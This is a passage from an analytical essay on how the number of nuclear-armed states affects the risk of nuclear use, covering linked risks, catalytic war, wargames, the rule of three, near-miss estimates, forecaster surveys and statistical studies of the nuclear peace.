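Real uncertainty is much wider than in this example. In March 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from 0.000000005 to 0.02 per cent, a factor of four million. An average of such estimates can mean very little. With equal weights, the highest estimate alone contributes 0.0025 per cent to the average, which is half a million times the lowest estimate. These forecasts covered one attack on one city in one month, so they do not measure how uncertain people should be about p in general.

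The fall from 99 to 54 per cent is not reassuring. The chance is not 54 per cent in either of the two possible worlds. The expected number of nuclear uses is the same as before, so a government that wants to prevent as many as possible has just as much reason to act.

### Risks that rise together

Possessors' risks can also be linked because one event affects several of them. Suppose that all nine act together or not at all, and that each still has a p of 0.5 per cent. The chance of any nuclear use in a year is then 0.5 per cent, instead of the 4.4 per cent when their risks are independent, but if one possessor used nuclear weapons, all nine would. With independent risks, the chance of all nine starting nuclear use in the same year would be 0.005^9, or about two in a billion trillion.

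A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose a general crisis occurs one year in ten, and each possessor has a 5 per cent chance of starting nuclear use in a crisis year and no chance in other years. Each possessor's long-run average risk is again 0.5 per cent a year.

| How the nine risks are linked | Any possessor starts nuclear use | Two or more do | All nine do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.4% | 0.09% | practically 0% |
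| General crisis one year in ten | 3.7% | 0.7% | practically 0% |
| All together or not at all | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Shared crises lower the yearly chance of any use by about a sixth and make use by two or more possessors about eight times as likely. These figures count only the possessors that start nuclear use, so retaliation would make use by two or more likelier still. However the risks are linked, the yearly chance of any use must lie between the highest single p and the sum of all of them, which here means between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent. A tenth possessor with a p of 0.5 per cent could therefore add between zero and 0.5 percentage points, as long as its arrival left the other nine unchanged.

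All of this assumes that each possessor's average risk stays fixed. A crisis that made some years more dangerous without making other years safer would raise total risk, however closely it linked the possessors' risks.

Alliances are the most obvious link. Narang and Sagan write that there were in effect three nuclear states during the Cold War: the United States with Britain and France, the Soviet Union, and China. If the three Western arsenals would always be used together, today's nine possessors behave like seven. At a p of 0.5 per cent, total risk falls from 4.4 to 3.4 per cent, but a war that involves one of the three involves all of them. Waltz thought this link was useful because Moscow had to consider that a move in Europe might lead Britain or France to retaliate and set off American forces as well. If he was right, the alliance also lowered the Soviet Union's p, and counting seven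 possessors instead of nine doesn't include that benefit.

Crises in different regions can be linked without an alliance. Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist writing in Narang and Sagan's collection, imagines a confrontation between the United States and China at the same time as one between India and Pakistan. China might refuse to stand down its nuclear forces, even if it wanted to calm the Americans, because that would leave it exposed to an India already on high alert. American planners have been studying similar combinations. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (2026), from CGSR, a research centre at the Livermore laboratory, draws on a wargame that opened with a Russian move into a Baltic state. The game was used to examine how the prospect of opportunistic aggression in a second region would alter the choices of the United States and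 its allies.

Warning systems are another possible common cause. Bracken's *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* treats the nuclear command systems of at least eighteen countries, nine of them nuclear-armed, as one interlinked global system. Whether such links are dangerous depends on how governments use them. Suppose two allies each have a radar with a 1 per cent chance of a serious false alarm in a year. The chance that at least one government gets a false alarm is about 2 per cent. If they share a single radar, the chance falls to 1 per cent, but both governments get the false alarm together, and each may take the other's reaction as confirmation. If they keep separate radars and neither acts until both radars show an attack, the chance that both give a false alarm in the same year is only 0.01 per cent, and the chance that both do so within the same ten minutes is far lower. However, waiting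 for both radars would slow their response to a real attack.

### Wars that a third party sets off

In a catalytic war, a third party links two possessors by setting off a nuclear war between them, on purpose or not. Kahn thought in 1962 that the spread of nuclear weapons would enable many states to start such a war and give some of them a reason to.

Kahn imagined missiles from submarines destroying two of a nation's cities, with its government unable to tell which of several countries had fired them. If the nation had one obvious enemy, another country might be able to attack more safely, because the blame would fall on that enemy. Kahn called this anonymous war. He also expected "arranged accidents", in which a large power stages or fakes a nuclear launch by a small one and then uses it as an excuse to disarm the small power by force. A small state without nuclear weapons is hard to portray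 as dangerous enough to justify an attack, so this tactic becomes possible only after the weapons have spread. Kahn thought the international system might have thirty or forty years before it reached breaking point.

On this argument, a new possessor weakens deterrence however careful it is, because deterrence works only if the victim can identify the attacker. If one of only two possessors suffers a nuclear attack, it knows who did it, but if there are nine possessors, it has eight suspects. A tenth would add another, even if it had no enemies and would never fire.

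Sixty-four years later, nobody has tried an anonymous nuclear attack. Satellites can detect a missile launch. They may not be able to show whose submarine fired it, but only a few states have such submarines. Scientists can often trace the material in a bomb, which is one reason Harvey Sapolsky, in Sokolski's collection, is willing to rely on deterrence in a world with more possessors. An instigator would also risk one of the victims eventually finding out. Kahn's scenario is possible, but it requires a government that is both very reckless and very confident of keeping its role secret.

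There is more historical evidence for a milder version, in which a country tries to draw in a stronger power by threatening a nuclear war rather than starting one. South Africa planned to reveal its six bombs in an emergency, first privately and then with a test, hoping to alarm the United States into helping. The plan shows that a government can value a tiny arsenal mainly for its effect on others.

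A catalytic war can also start without anyone planning it. Roberts (2000), in *Nuclear Multipolarity and Stability*, describes the old fear that a war between allies of the two superpowers would escalate and draw both of them in. Matthew Fuhrmann, another contributor to Sokolski's volume, thinks Washington would find it hard to stay out of a nuclear war between regional powers. During the Kargil war of 1999, American intelligence detected the movement of Pakistani nuclear weapons, and President Clinton warned Pakistan's prime minister not to use them. The warning may have helped to end the fighting. But if a regional power had already used a nuclear weapon, American intervention could have widened the war, and heavy American losses would have created pressure to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

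Even a small chance that a regional nuclear war will spread can matter. Suppose the risk of a regional nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, and one such war in ten draws in the great powers. That adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a great-power nuclear war. If that risk was previously 0.1 per cent, it has doubled, even though relations between the great powers have not worsened.

### Deterrence among three or more rivals

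Kahn said little about why a state would want two others to fight. Talmadge gives an example in which a third state can gain by staying out of a nuclear war. States A and B each have 25 nuclear weapons and go to war, after which A has ten left and B has two. If there are no other nuclear states, A has won in a sense. But if a rival, C, stayed out and still has 25 weapons, it now has more than twice as many as A and B combined and may be able to coerce both.

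A third state, C, can make war between A and B less likely or more likely. A and B have an extra reason not to fight, because even the victor would be vulnerable to C. But C has a reason to provoke them into fighting. Talmadge expects the restraint to be the stronger effect on rational leaders, who would see the danger in advance. Roberts was less sure that states would stay out of such a war, and thought that joining it late might look irresistible.

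Staying out of a nuclear war may not be safe either. In the early 1970s, American officials wanted an option to strike China if the United States went to war with the Soviet Union, so that China would not emerge as the dominant nuclear power. According to one newspaper account, American planners held back weapons for this purpose later in the decade. Soviet arms negotiators likewise said they would need a reserve to deal with Chinese forces. China, whose arsenal was small and primitive at the time, might have suffered a nuclear attack because it stayed out of the war.

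Such reserves also make arsenals grow. Talmadge describes a chain in which the United States cites China's build-up as a reason to improve its own forces. China is building up partly in response to the United States, but its build-up also threatens India. India's response to China improves India's ability to attack Pakistan's weapons, which gives Pakistan a reason to build more. Each country ends up with more weapons to fire, even though the number of possessors stays the same.

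Messages are harder to send when several rivals are watching. A government that puts its forces on alert to impress one enemy may frighten another that knows nothing about the dispute. Two nuclear confrontations took place at once in the autumn of 1969, and the governments involved misread each other in both.

After the Soviet Union and China fought on their border, the Soviets threatened to attack China's nuclear forces. Chinese leaders took little notice until they learned that Soviet officials had raised the idea with the Americans. Washington had discouraged it, but the Chinese did not know that. They concluded that the United States was on Moscow's side and was waiting to join the war late. Three times they convinced themselves that a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. They evacuated cities and put their own nuclear missiles on alert, which was dangerous in itself because the missiles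 used volatile liquid fuel.

In the same weeks, President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert. He hoped that the Soviet Union would notice, fear that he was mad enough to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and press North Vietnam to settle. Soviet leaders noticed but were unsure what he meant. When their ambassador met Nixon, the ambassador offered nothing new on Vietnam and complained that the United States was flirting with China. Talmadge thinks the Soviets plausibly took the alert to be about China. Soviet records are still closed, so Soviet leaders may equally have understood Nixon's message and decided not to act on it.

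None of the three governments used a nuclear weapon, and an optimist could fairly say that fear kept them careful. The episode is better evidence that the risks are linked than that p is high, because China's alert, the Soviet threats and perhaps the Soviet reading of Nixon's alert all depended on what one government believed about a third.

Nine possessors form 84 possible groups of three, but most are not real rivalries, just as Britain and France are not a hostile pair. Talmadge names three existing triangles: the United States with Russia and China, the United States with North Korea and China, and China with India and Pakistan. A nuclear Middle East could add others, such as Israel, Iran and Saudi Arabia. She particularly doubts that new possessors there could tell who had attacked them. If a cyberattack disabled a future Saudi command system, for example, the Saudis might not be sure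 whether Iran or Israel was responsible.

Talmadge judges that having several nuclear rivals strengthens deterrence only a little, because it was already strong, and creates more ways for an unintended war to start. Talmadge argues for the direction of each effect and makes a reasonable guess about its size. The argument is weaker if luck did more than deterrence to prevent nuclear war during the Cold War, because extra caution would then have more room to help.

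### Whether one use would lead to more

The counting formula gives the chance of at least one nuclear use but does not cover how a first use could change every other possessor's risk. If each of nine possessors has a 0.5 per cent annual risk, the average wait for the first use is about 23 years. The average wait for the next is about 12 years if the first use doubles every possessor's risk, and about 45 years if it halves that risk.

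Which is more likely depends largely on why governments have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. One explanation is fear of retaliation. Another is that no nuclear state has yet faced a threat serious enough to justify using them. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that a *nuclear taboo* had developed, a moral revulsion strong enough to restrain the United States even against enemies that could not retaliate in kind. Others see a tradition of prudence, in which each government avoids setting a precedent it might regret.

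A taboo against nuclear use lowers the risk from every possessor, so losing it would raise all of those risks together. Narang and Sagan doubt that the taboo is strong. Pakistan and North Korea rely on the threat of first use for their security, so they have an incentive to make it seem acceptable. In survey experiments, people in the United States, Israel, India and France have been willing to support nuclear use. But respondents don't have to give the order or live with the result, so the experiments are much better evidence about public opinion than about how a president would behave.

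Fuhrmann considers what would follow a third nuclear attack, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Britain took nuclear depth bombs to the South Atlantic during the Falklands War of 1982. If it had used one against Argentina, he suggests, other governments might have concluded that responsible countries could use nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack could also persuade states without the bomb to get one, either to copy the attacker or to protect themselves. China justified its first test in 1964 as an answer to American "nuclear blackmail". More cautious governments might develop the ability to build a weapon quickly without actually building one.

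A nuclear attack could instead strengthen the rules. Fuhrmann points out that governments have usually tightened them after a shock. India's nuclear test in 1974 led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which regulates nuclear trade. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme led to stronger inspections in 1997, and the exposure of the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan led to a Security Council resolution on export controls. The attacker might also suffer enough to discourage imitators. Other states could impose sanctions, form alliances against it or try to overthrow its leader, and its own allies might desert it. After Fidel Castro urged a nuclear attack on the United States in 1962, Khrushchev stopped trusting him and withdrew the short-range nuclear weapons he had meant to leave in Cuba.

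Fuhrmann expects the damage to outweigh any improvement. His examples of reform followed a test, a violation and a smuggling ring, none of which killed anyone in a nuclear explosion. The bombing of Japan, the only use of nuclear weapons in war, fits both predictions. It made other governments want the weapon, and the Soviet Union tested one within four years. It also left a horror of nuclear war that probably helped prevent another attack for eighty-one years.

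The circumstances of a nuclear attack would matter as much as the attack itself. Fuhrmann expects a harsher reaction to an attack on a city than to one on an army, and to an attack out of the blue than to one by a state fighting for its survival. If a rogue officer fired the weapon, other governments might focus on securing arsenals instead of punishing the state. The result would matter too. Sokolski cites the military strategist Andrew Marshall, who thought that nuclear use would probably set off widespread proliferation if it brought a military advantage. An attack that clearly failed would be a much less attractive example.

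### Simulated nuclear worlds

Because there are so few historical cases, some researchers have tried to create artificial ones. Brody (1963), in *Some systemic effects of the spread of nuclear weapons technology*, used simulation to study a future with many nuclear powers. His work dates from the early years of the Inter-Nation Simulation, which Bremer (1970), in *National and International Systems*, describes as a "man-machine simulation". People made decisions for imaginary nations within a set of programmed rules. Bremer later built an extended version that ran without human decision-makers.

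A simulation of this kind can be good for one purpose and poor for another. *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project* (Thorson, 1974) distinguishes several purposes, including organising research, describing the world, designing new institutions and choosing policies. A simulation only has to be coherent to suggest a possibility that nobody had thought of. Choosing a policy is much more demanding, because it requires knowing the probabilities of the different outcomes. If the simulation uses human players, its results also depend partly on who they are.

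The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, ran a nuclear game with seven players between November 2004 and January 2005. *Nuclear Games* (Spring, 2008) explains that the players roughly represented North Korea, South Korea, China, Japan, Taiwan, Russia and the United States, all nuclear-armed. Each player's arsenal was a gun, with 200 shots for each of the two largest powers and 15 for each of the others, though Russia's gun was liable to jam. In every round, each player chose an attitude to each of the others, from hostile to allied, and could draw, aim, fire, holster or give up its weapon. Players could also hide whether their weapon was drawn and hold a limited number of private conversations.

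The experts played the game four times to test whether missile defences cause instability. The arsenals were the same each time, but the rules differed on who could have a bullet-proof vest, which stood for a limited missile defence.

| Who could have defences | How the game ended | Hostile attitudes between players |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Shooting war | 2 to 4 |
| United States only | Shooting war; six players dead, United States badly wounded | 5 or 6 until round seven, then up to 19 |
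| Selected others, but not the United States | No shots | 6, falling to 3 |
| United States and selected others | No shots | Only between China and Taiwan |

Spring concluded that defences may well make a world of many nuclear powers more stable, but the evidence is thin. If defences made no difference and two of the four games were bound to end in war, both wars would fall in the first two games one time in six. Hostility was also higher when the United States alone had defences than when nobody did. Spring attributes this to miscalculations by an alliance of North Korea, China and Russia, and to the early end of the first game. He managed the game and could forbid moves that he judged out of character or disruptive to the test. His paper ends by praising President Bush's missile defence policy.

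A more basic limitation for studying the effect of numbers is that the game always had seven possessors, so it cannot show whether five would have been safer. It does illustrate how risks can be linked. Alliances formed and shifted during play, and in the second game a few miscalculations by one coalition led to the death of almost everyone. That outcome would be nearly impossible in a model with seven independent players.

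Computers have since made such exercises easier to repeat. The Heritage Foundation (2026) followed a table-top exercise on nuclear war with simulations by the AI model GPT-5.1, which ran each scenario 100 times while varying factors such as the cohesion of alliances and leaders' appetite for risk. A hundred runs show how far a result depends on those settings much better than one does, but they all come from the same model working from the same analysis. If the model is wrong about how frightened leaders behave, it is probably wrong in all 100 runs, and another thousand would not reveal the mistake.

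## What the record since 1945 can show

No state has carried out a nuclear attack since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. These 81 years show what actually happened, whereas games and computer simulations can only suggest what might happen. Optimists take the record as evidence that nuclear weapons make governments careful, while pessimists think the world has been lucky. The record limits how high the risk can plausibly have been, but it is far less useful for working out whether ten nuclear-armed states are more dangerous than nine.

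### The rule of three

Statisticians can put an upper limit on a risk even if the event has never happened. Suppose an event has a fixed chance p of happening in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make the observed result less likely than one in twenty. The highest value they keep satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

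because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can be fairly confident that the death rate is below 3 per cent, but not that it is zero.

If each year since 1945 is one trial for the whole world, the limit is 3/81, or 3.7 per cent a year. At any higher risk, the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without nuclear use would have been below 5 per cent. The limit is only an upper bound, since a risk of one in a million a year would also fit the record.

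Bayesian statisticians estimate p by starting with a spread of possible values, called a prior, and adjusting it to fit the evidence. If the prior treats every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the average value of p after 81 uneventful years is 1/83, or 1.2 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone with no prior knowledge, gives more weight to values near 0 and 100 per cent. It produces an average of 0.5/82, or 0.6 per cent, so the choice between these two priors changes the estimate by a factor of two.

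The upper limit also depends on the starting date. Counting from the day after Nagasaki leaves out the only nuclear war so far. Including August 1945 gives one nuclear war in about 82 years and raises the upper limit to nearly 6 per cent. One could argue for leaving that war out because nobody could retaliate in kind at the time, but that argument already assumes that retaliation is what prevents nuclear use.

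Counting each possessor's years separately gives more trials than counting calendar years. The nine current possessors and South Africa have accumulated about 505 state-years, so the upper limit on risk per possessor is about 0.6 per cent a year. That allows up to 5.4 per cent a year for nine possessors and about 12 per cent for twenty. The figure for nine is higher than the 3.7 per cent from counting calendar years, although both use the same facts. The world has had about six possessors on average since 1945, so if risk grows with their number, many of the years without catastrophic use carried less risk than a year does now.

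All of these limits depend on treating years or state-years as independent trials. If most of the danger came in a few crises, there have been far fewer trials. Steward counts the Cuban crisis of 1962, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the Kargil conflict of 1999 as crises in which nuclear war was a credible possibility. If each had a 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding it in all three was still 73 per cent. With only three trials, the one-in-twenty test rules out only a risk above 63 per cent per crisis.

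### Three models that fit equally well

The world's yearly risk might be independent of the number of possessors, proportional to that number, or proportional to the number of pairs of possessors. Since 1945 there have been about 1,550 pair-years, where a pair-year is two states both possessing nuclear weapons for one year. The table uses the rule of three to show the highest yearly risk consistent with the record under each possibility.

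| If the world's risk grows with | Exposure since 1945 | Limit per unit | 9 possessors | 10 possessors | 20 possessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither possessors nor pairs | 81 years | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Possessors | 505 state-years | 0.6% | 5.4% | 6% | 12% |
| Pairs of possessors | 1,550 pair-years | 0.19% | 7% | 9% | 37% |

For twenty possessors, the limits differ by a factor of ten. (The last figure simply adds up the risks of 190 pairs. Allowing for years in which two pairs would both start a war brings it down to about 31 per cent.)

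The record since 1945 cannot help us choose between the three models in the table. Under any of them, the chance of seeing no nuclear use depends only on the total number of uses expected over the period. Each model can be adjusted so that this number is one, which gives a 37 per cent chance of no use. The same is true of a model in which every new possessor makes the world safer.

Leaving out the friendly pairs doesn't solve the problem. There have been roughly 380 hostile pair-years, if the United States and China count as hostile since China's first test. The limit is then about 0.8 per cent a year for each hostile pair, or 5.5 per cent for the seven that exist today. If a nuclear-armed Iran added two more, the limit would be about 7 per cent. But this calculation assumes that risk grows with the number of hostile pairs, which cannot be tested against the record.

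Even if the record included some nuclear attacks, detecting the effect of one more possessor would take a very long time. Suppose each possessor has a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, independent of the others. The total risk is then about 1.8 per cent a year with nine possessors and about 2 per cent with ten. To detect that difference reliably by counting attacks, a conventional statistical test would need about 75,000 years of data with nine possessors and another 75,000 with ten.

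The record is much more useful for estimating the overall level of risk. Over 505 independent state-years, the chance of no nuclear use is 60 per cent if the annual risk per possessor is 0.1 per cent, and 0.6 per cent if that risk is 1 per cent. Someone who initially thought these two risks equally likely should be about 99 per cent confident in the lower one after seeing the record. The evidence is weaker if the same crises involve several possessors, but it still counts against the highest estimates.

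### Estimates that use near misses

Some analysts try to learn more from the record by looking at how close the world came to nuclear war. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Stanford professor Martin Hellman compares each year to a coin toss that has so far always landed on tails, meaning no nuclear war. He thinks the coin teetered on its edge in 1962, which is more worrying than if it had dropped flat.

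His model for this approach is Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Before July 2000 it had never had a fatal crash, but its tyres had failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the crash that month, a burst tyre ruptured a tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. Burst tyres and ruptured tanks had happened before, so an analyst could have estimated the danger in advance.

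In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) puts the chance of nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year. He rules out 10 per cent because the chance of going sixty years without a nuclear war would then be less than one in 500. He thinks 0.1 per cent is too low because it would mean that present policies could continue for about a thousand years before a full-scale nuclear war. That leaves 1 per cent as the nearest power of ten, with a range from roughly 0.3 to 3 per cent.

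The reasoning behind the rule of three also gives a strong case against 10 per cent. The case against 0.1 per cent depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. Hellman expects about fifteen crises of that size in a thousand years and thinks at least one would probably lead to nuclear war. Kennedy put the chance of war in 1962 at between one in three and one in two, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at one in a hundred. If each crisis has a one in three chance of ending in war, the chance that at least one of fifteen does so is 99.8 per cent. At Bundy's figure it is 14 per cent, so someone who agrees with Bundy has little reason to reject 0.1 per cent.

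Near misses are also hard to turn into numbers. Hellman suggests around a 25 per cent chance that the Soviet submarine would have fired its nuclear torpedo, partly because one of the two officers in the reported argument wanted to use it. This is a reasonable start, but counting officers gives very little information about what they would have done.

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimates the Cold War risk in more detail, adding together the risks from crises, from mishaps such as false alarms, and from a general conventional war turning nuclear. For each, he starts with a prior and adjusts it to fit what happened.

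For crises, Lundgren starts with Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates of the chance that the Cuban crisis would lead to nuclear war, which average 21 per cent. He lowers that figure because the crisis ended without a major military attack, then assumes that all the Cold War's crises together were as dangerous as two Cuban crises. This gives a 14.3 per cent chance of nuclear war from crises. For mishaps, he weights each incident by risk, giving the most weight to missile warnings that left leaders only minutes to decide. The weights add up to 100 units of risk, and he counts one case among them where somebody mistook a mishap for an attack. He estimates that mishaps had a 34.9 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war during the Cold War.

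Crises and mishaps together give a 44.3 per cent chance over 44 years, or about 1.3 per cent a year. Lundgren then adds the risk from conventional war and allows that the Cold War could have had more crises and mishaps than it did. The total rises to 60.9 per cent, or 2.1 per cent a year.

These results depend heavily on one incident. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Lundgren nevertheless counts this as the one case in which a mishap was mistaken for an attack, because the system had failed and Petrov had no technical grounds for overruling it. If the incident had never happened, the estimated risk from mishaps would be 14.6 per cent instead of 34.9.

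Lundgren also tested his seven main assumptions. Halving or doubling all of them in the same direction moves his estimate from 44.3 per cent down to 7.3 or up to 91.2, which over 44 years corresponds to about 0.2 or 5.4 per cent a year. He argues that his average is still the best estimate unless better evidence emerges. That is fair, but the range includes almost everything that optimists and pessimists have said about the risk during the Cold War.

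Neither Hellman's estimate nor Lundgren's depends on the number of possessors, but Lundgren's calculations show how much the risk could change while that number stayed the same. He estimates that the Cuban crisis had a 14.1 per cent chance of causing nuclear war. He assumes that from the mid-1970s both superpowers were under pressure to launch their missiles on warning, before incoming ones could land, and he puts the risk from a similar crisis in those years at 36.9 per cent. If he is right, a change in alert procedures could more than double the danger of a crisis, whereas a tenth possessor of average risk would raise the total risk by about a ninth.

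### What forecasters think

Another approach is to ask people to estimate the risk. Open Nuclear Network (2024) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked nuclear experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events, how likely it was that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters, according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. Spread evenly over about 21 years, these come to roughly 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year. The superforecasters' annual figure is about a twentieth of Hellman's estimate for a major nuclear war.

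Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts to estimate the risk at about 1.1 per cent a year for any nuclear war and 0.38 per cent for one between the United States and Russia. On those figures, nearly two-thirds of the yearly risk comes from wars that don't involve both of the first two nuclear states. This gives pessimists some support, because most of those wars would be impossible if only those two states had the bomb. But the estimates depend on a judgement about which rivalries are dangerous now, and the rivalry between the first two might have gone differently if no other state had acquired the bomb.

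Observers' estimates of the risk of nuclear war can change quickly. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* noted that they "mushroomed" during the war in Ukraine, as Russia retaliated for the attack on the Kerch Bridge. The risk may well have risen that week, but nobody could check the size of the increase.

A survey meant to learn about proliferation from forecasters has to ask for the probability of nuclear war both if a particular state gets the bomb and if it doesn't. The 2024 survey also asked how specific geopolitical developments would affect the risk, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard. This is the right kind of question because a forecaster may be wrong about the overall risk and still have a sensible view of how much a development would change it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) suggests that forecasts could also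 help analysts find out why they disagree. For a tenth nuclear-armed state, they might disagree about how the new government would behave or how its enemies would react.

### Only survivors can look back

The calculations so far treat the absence of nuclear use as ordinary evidence. One objection is that people can only observe a history in which they survived. If a nuclear war had killed everybody in 1983, nobody would be alive to estimate the risk from 81 years without nuclear use. Survivors would see such a record however dangerous the world had been, so perhaps they should learn nothing from it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the *anthropic shadow* in 2010.

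The objection applies only to wars that would leave no survivors. Most imaginable first uses, such as an attack on a ship, an air base or a single city, would leave billions of people alive. Even in Lundgren's worst case, a nuclear winter that kills 80 per cent of humanity, hundreds of millions of people would have survived a Cold War nuclear exchange and could have looked back on it. The absence of smaller attacks is therefore real evidence.

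How much the objection matters depends on the share of first uses that would end in extinction. If the share is one in ten, the record limits only the risk of the other nine-tenths, and the ceiling on the world's yearly risk of first use rises from 3.7 to 4.1 per cent. If it were nine in ten, the ceiling would be 37 per cent. Few people think extinction is nearly that likely after a first use, so the objection hardly changes the limits for first use. It weakens a limit on the risk of extinction itself much more.

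Philosophers also disagree about whether survivors should ignore their survival when judging how much danger they faced. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have noticed any other result, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival since 1945 is some evidence that the danger was low. Those who would ignore survival reply that if there were a great many prisoners, a few would survive by luck, and only those few could ask why they had survived.

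McNamara made a different claim, that the danger had been high and the world had escaped it by luck. Hellman grants that if McNamara is right, even a risk of 10 per cent a year might deserve another look. Near misses help to assess McNamara's claim, because people who survive a dangerous world still see its false alarms and crises. A record with many close calls but no catastrophe fits his account better than one with no close calls at all.

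### Risk that falls over time

The rule of three also assumes that the risk has stayed the same since 1945. If it has changed, the same record is consistent with very different levels of risk today.

| How the world's yearly risk has changed since 1945 | Limit in 1945 | Limit today |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by 5% of its value each year | 15% | 0.2% |
| Stayed the same | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Rose by about 5% of its value each year | 0.2% | 15% |

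The lack of nuclear use since 1945 is therefore consistent with opposite views of how the risk has changed. An optimist can believe that the early Cold War was very dangerous and the present is safe because governments have learned to manage their weapons, while a pessimist who thinks new rivalries are making things worse can believe the reverse.

The future chance of nuclear war depends just as much on the trend. If the yearly risk stays constant, the cumulative chance of war approaches certainty, unlike when the risk falls fast enough. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) proved in *The Probability of Nuclear War* that a fall by a fixed proportion each year is fast enough, whatever the starting level.

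For small risks, the total over all future time is about

1 − e^(−p/r)

where p is now the world's risk in the first year and r is the proportion by which it falls each year. Take a risk that starts at 2 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its value each year. The yearly risks add up to 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, and the total chance of war is about 33 per cent. With a yearly fall of 1 per cent, the total is 87 per cent, and with a fall of 10 per cent it is 18.

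Avenhaus and colleagues also showed that war still becomes certain in the long run if the yearly percentage reduction in risk shrinks at a constant rate. Suppose the risk again starts at 2 per cent and falls by 5 per cent in the first year, but each later reduction is only 95 per cent as large as the one before. The risk then levels off at about 0.7 per cent a year. Governments could end up in this position if they make the easy improvements first and then run out of ideas.

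By the same calculation, if a tenth possessor raises the world's risk by a ninth while that risk is falling by 5 per cent a year, the newcomer cancels about two years of progress. That matters little if the risk keeps falling, but if the decline has stopped, the extra risk remains every year and it is harder to argue that the quiet decades since 1945 will continue.

### Whether nuclear-armed states fight each other less

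No nuclear attacks have occurred since 1945, so political scientists have studied wars, crises and smaller disputes instead. Most of their data consist of one observation per year for each pair of states.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found support for both sides. Disputes and wars were more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, but war was much less likely when both did. Steward reports that non-nuclear pairs were between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times as likely to go to war as nuclear pairs (95 per cent confidence interval).

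The raw numbers cannot support anything of the kind. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, sets them out:

| Pairs of states | Years with a war | Years without |
|---|---|---|
| Both with nuclear weapons | 0 | 805 |
| All others | 62 | 454,752 |

The other pairs had a war about once in 7,300 pair-years. At that rate, 805 pair-years would contain 0.11 wars on average. Even if nuclear weapons had no effect, there would be a 90 per cent chance of finding none.

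Statisticians call this problem *separation*. If one group has no wars, the estimate that best fits the data is that war in that group is impossible, so the estimated effect grows without limit. A program that reports a finite number stopped while the estimate was still growing. Bell and Miller (2013) reran the study using the data and code that Rauchhaus had deposited with the journal. They said a computational error had overstated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million.

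In their full reanalysis, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) found that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs. They used Firth's method, which keeps the estimates finite. But their results depended on whether the conflict over Kargil counted as a war. Scholars usually count a conflict as a war if at least 1,000 people die in battle, and a difference of about a hundred deaths determines whether Kargil qualifies.

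| How Kargil is treated | Risk of war for non-nuclear pairs, relative to nuclear pairs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Not a war | 1.6 times | 0.09 to 30 times |
| A war | 0.5 times | 0.08 to 3 times |

These figures, which Steward reproduces, suggest some deterrence in the first row and more war in the second. Both intervals are so wide that they are consistent with nuclear weapons making war much less likely or much more likely. Bell and Miller's result is therefore weak evidence that nuclear weapons have no effect, and much better evidence that nobody can measure the effect this way.

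Firth's method is also biased. In the simplest case, it adds half an observation to each of the four cells in the table of raw numbers. Half a war in 806 pair-years is a higher rate than 62.5 wars in about 455,000, so war looks roughly four and a half times as common among nuclear pairs, although they had no wars. Beiser-McGrath recommends a different prior, which keeps the estimate in the same direction as the data. When he applied both methods to the effect of economic sanctions on war, where the data have the same gap, the estimate from his preferred prior largely reproduced that prior because the data added little information.

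### Comparing rivals with strangers

Bell and Miller point out that nuclear-armed states have other reasons not to fight, since they are often far apart and even a conventional war between great powers would be very destructive. Pooling the data also means comparing India and Pakistan with pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey, which is not very useful.

Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, examined 44 nuclear pairs over 1,115 pair-years between 1954 and 2010. Twenty-five of the pairs had no militarised conflict. India and Pakistan accounted for less than 2 per cent of the pair-years but about a quarter of the conflict, by the study's measure of intensity. The average level of conflict across all nuclear pairs is therefore a poor description of any one of them.

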